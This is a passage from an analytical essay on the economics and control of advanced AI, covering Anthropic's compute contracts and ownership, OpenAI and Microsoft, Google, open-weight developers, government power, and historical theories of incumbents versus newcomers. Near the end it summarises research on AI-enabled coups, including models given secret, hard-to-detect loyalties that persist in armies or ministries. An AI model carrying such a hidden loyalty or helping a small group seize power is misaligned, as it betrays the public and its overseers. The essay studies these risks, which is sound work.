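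Investors who hold such notes record the opposite entry. Fortune reported that Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. These gains depend heavily on estimates. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 percent of its revenue, or about $9 billion of $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Its suppliers have therefore been receiving a smaller share of its revenue as that revenue has grown rapidly.

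By November 2026 Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing. According to its final prospectus, the payments due by the end of September 2027 come to about $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The table combines the contract terms from Zinner with the updated minimum payments from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

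| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious, uncorrected breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious, uncorrected breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious, uncorrected breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
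| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity. The SpaceXAI contracts are easier to leave, but SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, can cancel them too. From December 2026, SpaceXAI was due to supply capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter, so Anthropic would struggle to cope with a sudden cancellation.

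Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom, which leases it chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. Under normal conditions, the notes carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

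The cloud providers also control much of Anthropic's distribution. Their online marketplaces brought in 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. The marketplaces bill the customer, take a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. In Teece's terms, the marketplaces are complementary assets that large firms built long before Anthropic existed.

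### Who owns Anthropic and who governs it

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, before a small dilution from extra shares, according to the final prospectus cited by Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Newer investors did well too. Menlo and Lightspeed, two venture capital firms that had backed Anthropic while it was private, each held a stake worth $25 billion after the IPO, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

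Other established firms bought shares at the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of TSMC had paid about $26 billion for non-voting shares. Five of the seven already sold it chips or computing, directly or through partners, so part of their money will come back to them as revenue. If a supplier buys $10 billion of shares and Anthropic spends the money on that supplier's computers, the supplier gets both the shares and a sale for only the cost of providing the computers, though it also becomes more dependent on one customer.

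Control of Anthropic belongs mainly to a company owned by its founders and to a trust, and the shares that give them their votes carry no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to choose three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the other four, and the trustees choose their own successors.

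The founders therefore cannot appoint a majority of the board by themselves. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If so, the trust has the most power when people at Anthropic disagree with each other.

The suppliers have another kind of influence because their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that any of them had used those rights to pressure Anthropic. A supplier with a large stake in Anthropic also has a reason not to damage it.

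### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, and Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it in 2019. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new for-profit company, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which kept the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so Microsoft's and the foundation's percentages have probably fallen.

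OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-November 2026, so most reliable figures on its finances come from its partners' accounts. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses cut its own profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, OpenAI's reorganisation gave Microsoft an accounting gain of $7.6 billion. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that customers had contracted to pay it about $625 billion, roughly 45 percent of it from OpenAI. Much of Microsoft's contracted revenue therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to pay, while OpenAI relies on Microsoft's data centres.

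AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at about $730 billion, including about $300 billion with the software company Oracle. This tally is only a rough guide because it counts some contracts at their maximum value, and its figure for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is well below the total in Anthropic's own filing. Few of OpenAI's cancellation terms are public. OpenAI now has contracts with at least three large suppliers, so it depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023, when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider.

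OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company, so Microsoft has a large economic interest without formal control. But formal control proved weak in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

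Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable public test. The OpenAI episode suggests that a body with the legal power to choose a developer's leaders may be unable to use that power if the staff can leave for a supplier that has spare computers and is ready to hire them.

### Google

Google is the incumbent with the strongest position across the whole industry. It has designed its own AI chips (TPUs) for more than a decade, although other companies manufacture them. It also owns data centres and develops the Gemini models, which it can offer to people who already use its search engine, phones and office software. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so it can fund new models from the profits of its existing businesses, while newcomers have to raise money.

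Despite this strength, Google did not reach the mass market until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot that it did not release to the public. The replacement effect gave Google a reason to wait, because people who get answers from a chatbot may click on fewer search advertisements. Google also had a reputation for accurate answers to protect, much as IBM had a reputation for reliability when it entered personal computers. Google has since caught up, and its Gemini 4 models are among the strongest available.

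Google can also gain when a customer prefers Claude to Gemini. Suppose a business moves $100 of spending from Google's model to Anthropic's. If Anthropic spends $55 of that on computing, including $20 with Google, Google gets back a fifth of the lost revenue. Its shares in Anthropic also entitle it to about 13 percent of any profit. In the warehouse example, Alder similarly sold sensors to the firm that had overtaken it.

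Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes through special shares. Founder control at Anthropic therefore follows an established pattern in technology companies, and the unusual part of its structure is the trust.

### Open-weight developers

The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, come from China. Moonshot, a newcomer founded in 2023, published the parameters of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026. In early December, the model led the open-weight models on an independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba, an established online retailer and cloud provider, has also published many models. It disclosed in 2024 that it had acquired about 36 percent of Moonshot for roughly $800 million, so the two companies have ties similar to those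 between Amazon and Anthropic.

Developers find it hard to profit from a model once they publish its weights, because any company with suitable chips can then offer it to customers, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Most of the value then goes to users and to the owners of the chips. Matsuoka reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched leading closed models on some coding tests at about a sixth of the price.

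A company with a cloud business can still earn money by renting out the computers that run its free models, which helps explain why Alibaba published its models. But Alibaba did not release the parameters of Qwen4-Max, the flagship model it launched in November 2026, according to Bloomberg. Customers still pay for closed models despite cheap alternatives. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

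A developer that publishes its model's parameters also gives up control over who uses the model. It can cut off a customer who reaches a model over the internet, but it cannot recall parameters people have already downloaded.

### What governments can do

Governments can restrict these companies without owning a share in them. The American military designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after a dispute over Claude. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

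The government was therefore objecting to the developer's control over the technology, not to its profits. The government's legal position is less secure than the ruling suggests. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic has grown rapidly despite the designation, presumably because most of its customers don't work for the military. The designation would matter much more to a developer that depended on defence contracts.

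The American government also has power over developers in other countries because they need advanced chips. Chinese companies had been getting around export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Moonshot has succeeded in the market, but The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips overseas.

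The European Union's power comes from the size of its market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was about $403 billion, so its largest possible fine would be about $12 billion. A company with Alphabet's profits could pay that, so the power to keep a model off the European market may be the stronger threat. By early December the Commission had not fined a leading developer or restricted the sale of its models, although Reuters relayed a report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

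### Firms that use AI

Businesses that buy AI have had mixed results. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40 percent reported disappointing cost savings. The gains from electrification were similarly delayed, because many factories added motors long before they reorganised the work. A company could also gain more from better products than from lower costs.

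*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) found that companies benefited from AI mainly through better products. The study used job advertisements and employment histories to estimate how many people with AI skills worked at American listed companies between 2010 and 2018. Fast-growing companies might hire more of everyone, so the study also used differences in the supply of AI graduates from the universities where each company usually recruited. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's share of AI staff went with about 20 percent more sales growth over eight years. The gains were concentrated among companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

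In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI helped small newcomers. They divided China into areas of about 5 square kilometres and mapped more than 12 million companies registered between 2021 and 2024. They compared areas where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other areas of the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People in the areas with AI patents were presumably quicker to see how to use the new tools.

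The method compares the change in company registrations in areas with AI patents to the change elsewhere in the same city. If new registrations rose from 20 to 28 per quarter in areas with AI patents and from 10 to 13 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 8 − 3 = 5. Cai and colleagues' actual estimate was also about five extra companies per area each quarter, which adds up to about 51,000 nationwide, or 6 percent of all new registrations. All of the increase came from companies with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), while registrations of larger companies fell. New companies had smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were starting a business for the first time.

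Several checks support a link with AI. Areas with many patents in other fields showed almost no comparable increase, and the effect disappeared when the researchers assigned the "AI" label to areas at random. The national total is less certain, because it assumes that the other areas were unaffected. If some founders registered in one part of a city instead of another, the true increase was smaller. In July 2024, China also began requiring shareholders to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gave founders everywhere a reason to register smaller companies. Comparing areas within a city removes the rule's influence only if it was equally strong in each area.

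The Chinese and American findings are compatible, partly because the technology changed. Before 2018 a company usually had to hire specialists and train models on its own data, which favoured large firms. By 2023 a founder working alone could rent a capable model for a small monthly fee. The studies also covered different firms. Babina and colleagues studied listed companies, few of which are start-ups. Cai and colleagues used company registrations, which don't show how much established firms gained, or how many of the new companies survived or made a profit. Thousands of dot-coms were also cheap to start, and many of them failed.

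## How well does history predict who will control advanced AI?

The theories of why incumbents or newcomers win make different predictions about AI, and events since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provide an early test of most of them. None has been entirely right. The theories also rest on less historical evidence than it appears, and AI differs from electricity and computers in ways that could make the past a poor guide.

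### The theories' record so far

| Theory | Prediction for AI | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | Firms with old profits to protect wait until a rival threatens them | Good: Google held back its chatbot, then responded to ChatGPT |
| Disruptive innovation | Newcomers grow with a worse product that the leaders' best customers ignore | Poor for the leading developers, undecided for open-weight models |
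| Complementary assets | Owners of chips, data centres and distribution take most of the profit | Good on profit, weaker on market value and control |
| Industry life cycle | Many firms enter, then a shakeout leaves a few large ones | Partly right: few frontier developers, but many firms building applications |
| Perez's cycle, if AI is a late technology | The largest established companies absorb AI | Mixed: they own large stakes in newcomers without controlling them |
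| Diffusion across nations | Countries that use AI widely gain more than those that lead in building it | Too early to judge |

The replacement effect explains less than the table suggests, because when combined with Gilbert and Newbery's argument about pre-emption, it can account for both an incumbent that waits and one that rushes. A fair test would require a measure, taken before ChatGPT, of how seriously Google took the threat.

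ChatGPT resembled a disruptive product in one respect, since it made mistakes that a search engine would not. But Google's users tried it immediately, so OpenAI could not grow unnoticed in a neglected market. The business blog A Smart Bear argues that disruption theory does not apply to AI, because start-ups lack most of their usual advantages over large companies. Google's path is closer to a case in *Disruptive Timing*, in which an incumbent cannot respond at first but later switches to the new technology and coexists with the newcomer. Open-weight models fit Christensen's description better than ChatGPT does. They are somewhat worse than the best closed models, but they cost much less and keep improving. They have not yet displaced the leaders.

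The best forecast came from Teece's framework of complementary assets, which Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) applied to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expected an oligopoly. The economist Joshua Gans read the paper as predicting that an existing large firm would win.

The profits of chip makers and cloud providers fit the forecast. Anthropic's rise does not fit Gans's reading of it, probably because several companies owned the scarce infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might all have been better off if none had supplied newcomers, but each gained by supplying one if the others would do so anyway.

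### Two dated forecasts

In September 2025, Jerry Neumann predicted in Colossus that only a few model companies would survive, each funded and owned by the largest technology firms. He looks right so far about the number of companies. He is partly right about funding and ownership, because the large firms provided much of the funding but the founders and a trust control Anthropic.

Neumann also advised anyone who had not yet invested in a model company to stay away. Anthropic raised money that month at a valuation of $183 billion, and was worth more than nine times as much when it listed 14 months later. Some of that increase came from selling new shares, but a late investor still did very well. Neumann thought chip suppliers' share prices already reflected the spending to come, so he expected no pleasant surprises for their shareholders either. He was right about Nvidia, which was worth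 more than $4 trillion when he wrote and $3.6 trillion in November 2026, but memory makers gained from a shortage that few people had foreseen. He gave no date for his final outcome, so he could still turn out to be right if a large technology company takes control of a leading developer.

In March, Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that AI models were becoming a cheap utility. He wrote that open-weight models had caught up for most tasks and that customers could switch between companies' models in an afternoon. Prices would therefore fall towards the cost of running a model, and the profit would go to firms with private data, trusted products and close ties to customers. Grogan compared model developers to early electric utilities, which earned a regulated margin while others profited from the power. He expected the stock market to end the developers' high valuations,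 since public investors would judge them on their finances.

So far, the stock market has moved the other way. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to more than four times that by the end of its first day of trading. A few weeks of share prices don't settle the question, but customers have also kept paying for closed models. The comparison with utilities is flawed too, because early electricity companies were local monopolies with regulated prices. A business that can switch AI suppliers in an afternoon is more like a customer of the container shipping lines, which competed until their profits disappeared.

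*Up the Stack* proposes that developers could escape this trap by selling finished products, building their models deeply into large companies' operations and making it expensive for those companies to leave. The application companies that Grogan expects to prosper would then have to compete with their own suppliers. Neumann similarly predicted that model companies would take the earnings of any successful application by charging it more or offering a rival product.

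Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* predicts that a financial crash will shift the gains away from the early winners. Overbuilding would bankrupt them and leave cheap infrastructure behind, and most of the value would then go to whoever owns the assets that are still scarce, as happened with optical fibre. Anthropic's lease commitments would make it vulnerable if demand stopped growing.

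### A small and biased sample

Newcomers did not clearly win all three of electrification, computing and the internet, and even if they had, three wins would be weak evidence that newcomers usually win. If they generally won only 37 percent of the time, they would still win three in a row about once in twenty tries. Computing and the internet also overlap, since the internet ran on computers and Microsoft was prominent in both. If those two count as one case, leaving two in total, newcomers would win both about once in twenty tries even with a success rate of 22 percent.

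Dividing each technology into markets, such as mainframes, microprocessors and browsers, gives more cases but not many more independent ones. For example, IBM's choice of Microsoft's operating system in 1980 affected who won several later markets.

Most of the evidence is American, and the outcome sometimes differed elsewhere. A telegraph company became a leader in electrical equipment in Germany but not in the United States, and Japanese vacuum-tube makers succeeded in transistors while most American ones failed.

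Historians also choose technologies that succeeded, which leaves out an unknown number that fell short of expectations. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to transform the whole economy. If it had, it would now be a standard case that favoured incumbents, since General Electric and Westinghouse built most of the early American reactors.

Hindsight also affects which companies are labeled newcomers. Historians can call RCA new because of its founding date or old because of its assets, and they already know what happened to it when they choose. Forecasters can avoid this by setting the labels in advance. For example, they could decide now whether Anthropic would count as a win for newcomers if it prospered while still run by its founders but used Google's chips.

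Most historical studies measure sales, profits or share prices, which are weak evidence of who controls a technology. General Electric, for example, profited from electricity for a century without controlling how its customers used it.

### Training costs and forewarned incumbents

Training a leading model costs far more than it cost to start most earlier technology companies. According to Grogan, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the cost would likely reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. If only the richest companies can pay that much, incumbents should win.

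Grogan replies that engineering can replace spending. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million to train a model that matched one of OpenAI's best in January 2025. OpenAI also used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and relied more on later stages of training. But DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. Developers also need computers to serve their customers, and Anthropic's spending on computers for this purpose was still rising in 2026.

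High costs are not inherent to AI. Moggi points out that the rule-based systems of the 1950s to 1980s needed little capital, and that no small group of companies dominated them. If researchers found a method that learned well from little data, large companies would again have less of an advantage.

Today's incumbents also had more warning than stagecoach owners or gas companies did. *Coopting Disruption* (2024) notes that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook each displaced earlier leaders, but that in twenty years no newcomer had used a new technology to threaten them. It argues that they have learned to identify technologies that could displace them early, invest in the start-ups developing them, and decide which start-ups get the resources they need to grow.

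Amazon's and Microsoft's investments in AI developers match that description closely. But incumbents have not always been able to protect themselves, even with warning. IBM anticipated competition from DEC, and Google's own researchers published the design behind ChatGPT. Investing early has given the large firms a share of the newcomers' gains but has not so far stopped them from becoming serious competitors.

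### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could last much longer than in the past if a developer's models speed up its own research. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

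The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

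A second METR report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured how long skilled humans take to do tasks that models complete half the time. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months on the report's tasks, which were mostly software. Models did worse where the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

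Real work may also be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the forecast task length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times the actual length at Google.

Whether the process feeds on itself depends on a loop described by Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*: better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort, which produces better models. Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little without a matching increase in computing for experiments. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of that argument, but a shortage of computing could still slow progress later. Davidson thinks the evidence could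 go either way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident, and expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Faster research can shorten a developer's lead or lengthen it, depending on how much its rivals also speed up. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another at the old pace of progress. If AI doubles both developers' pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower can cover it in three months. If the leader's pace doubles while the follower's rises by only 50%, the gap grows within a year to 12 months of progress at the old pace. The lead is more likely to shorten if the leader sells its best models, because rivals can then use them too, and more likely to lengthen if the leader keeps them for its own research.

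In the past, a firm's lead has sometimes helped it get further ahead. In Klepper's account of the industry life cycle, large manufacturers gain more from research, which makes them larger still. But newcomers got around IBM's lead by selling to customers whom IBM served badly. This would be harder to do in AI if a leading developer's AI could enter each new market as quickly as a start-up could.

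### Replaceable workers

Earlier machines mostly took over physical work and left people the work that required thought. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what role would remain for human brains once machines could do that work too. If AI could replace most workers instead of making them more productive, employers would have little reason to compete for staff, and a larger share of the gains would go to the owners of AI.

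The usual reply is that partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose a consultant spends eight hours analysing a client's problem and two hours in meetings. If AI does the analysis, the consultant can serve five times as many clients, and time for meetings becomes the limit. For this reason, Neumann expects services that require personal contact to become more expensive and take up a larger share of household spending. The argument no longer holds if AI can do the meetings too.

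If a developer could do its research with AI, there would also be fewer people with the experience to start a rival. Employees who left established companies helped found Fairchild, Conner Peripherals and Anthropic. The developer would also have less to fear from a walkout. In 2023, employees' threat to leave OpenAI helped Sam Altman return to the company.

### Copying the leader

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model in minutes, which rivals could not do with a power station or a chip factory. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to weaken other large firms. Meta began publishing capable models in 2023, and Alibaba later did the same. If followers stay only months behind and give their models away, no developer can charge high prices for long.

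Companies that release open models can stop when it no longer suits them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer that chooses how open to be over two periods. More openness increases use of its model, and so its revenue, in the first period, but beyond a certain threshold the customer switches to a rival in the second. The developer therefore has a reason not to exceed that threshold. Alibaba may have made a similar calculation when it withheld the parameters of Qwen4-Max.

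According to MIT Sloan's account of the work by Azoulay and colleagues, openness alone does not end monopolies, because dominant firms will probably still control critical infrastructure. The Chinese developers of the best open-weight models need advanced chips, and American export rules limit their supply.

### Earlier government involvement

Governments usually took decades to regulate earlier technologies. American states began setting electricity prices about 25 years after Edison opened his New York power station, but the American government tried to override Anthropic's terms of use within five years of the company's founding. Grogan sees that attempt as part of a pattern in which governments took control of the strategic uses of nuclear technology, space launch and telecommunications, whoever had developed them.

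Grogan says the government rejected Anthropic's restrictions and, a day later, accepted substantively the same ones from OpenAI. He concludes that it objected more to a private company's freedom to withdraw its service than to the restrictions. A company cannot withdraw a model whose weights the government holds, so he expects governments to prefer open-weight models for military work.

Early government involvement is less unusual than it seems from the comparison with electricity. The American government was the main early customer for computers and encouraged the creation of RCA. Its involvement has sometimes helped incumbents and sometimes newcomers. Military orders strengthened IBM, while the 1956 settlement with AT&T gave new firms free use of AT&T's patents. Grogan concedes that the government failed to stop strong encryption from spreading. A government that controlled the most capable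 models itself would be new, and the contest between incumbents and newcomers would then matter much less.

### Could control of AI become political power?

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this old limit on power, because AI systems that could do those jobs might not refuse.

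"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or a company could openly make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty that is hard to detect and that remains when an army or ministry adopts the model. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and use it for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. This last risk grows if AI speeds up research and the leading developer keeps its best models private.

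Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to AI. A small group with a very large, fast AI workforce might get around them without a coup, while elections continued but mattered less.

These writers fear an outcome far more extreme than a monopoly. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes it as the enduring and severe disempowerment of most people in the world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of world output. But that revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Another year of such growth would bring it to about 0.7 percent, although growth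 that fast rarely lasts.

No electricity, computing or internet company came close to ruling a country. When Congress ordered the break-up of most electricity holding companies, their owners could not resist because they depended on courts, banks and employees who obeyed the law. This history is reassuring only if AI companies continue to depend on other people as much as those owners did.

### The case for ordinary spread

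Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which they also regard as normal despite their enormous effects. In slides on the argument, Narayanan separates four stages: inventing a method, developing products, early adoption and wider adaptation. For example, a language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. The first stage can move quickly while the later ones remain slow, because organisations have to change how they work and make the results safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, which would give competitors, courts and legislatures time to respond.

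Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system has only as much power as people give it, and they can limit that with audits, monitoring and narrow permissions. *AI as Normal Technology* opposes restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, arguing that this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* accepts that wider access can guard against a takeover but warns that spreading powerful capabilities also carries risks. Rules meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals may therefore strengthen the companies allowed to build them.

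The history of electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will be adopted slowly, as do the many companies disappointed by their savings from AI. But slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not limit what a developer or an army does with AI internally. A developer can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes. The two sides therefore disagree most about how much power a single organisation could gain before everyone else adapts.

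| What to watch | Would favour extreme concentration | Would favour ordinary spread |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | They fall years behind the leaders | They stay months behind |
| The strongest models | Developers keep them for internal use | Developers sell them soon after training |
| Research that needs judgement | AI does it well and progress keeps accelerating | People or experiments remain the bottleneck |
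| Developers' staff | Numbers fall sharply while progress continues | Developers keep competing for researchers |
| Courts and legislatures | Developers or leaders with AI evade their decisions | Their decisions still change what developers do |

The first two rows need to be read together. Published models can appear to keep up with the leaders only because the leaders have not released their best work. METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models is therefore especially valuable, and similar access to other developers' models would show whether one of them is pulling away.
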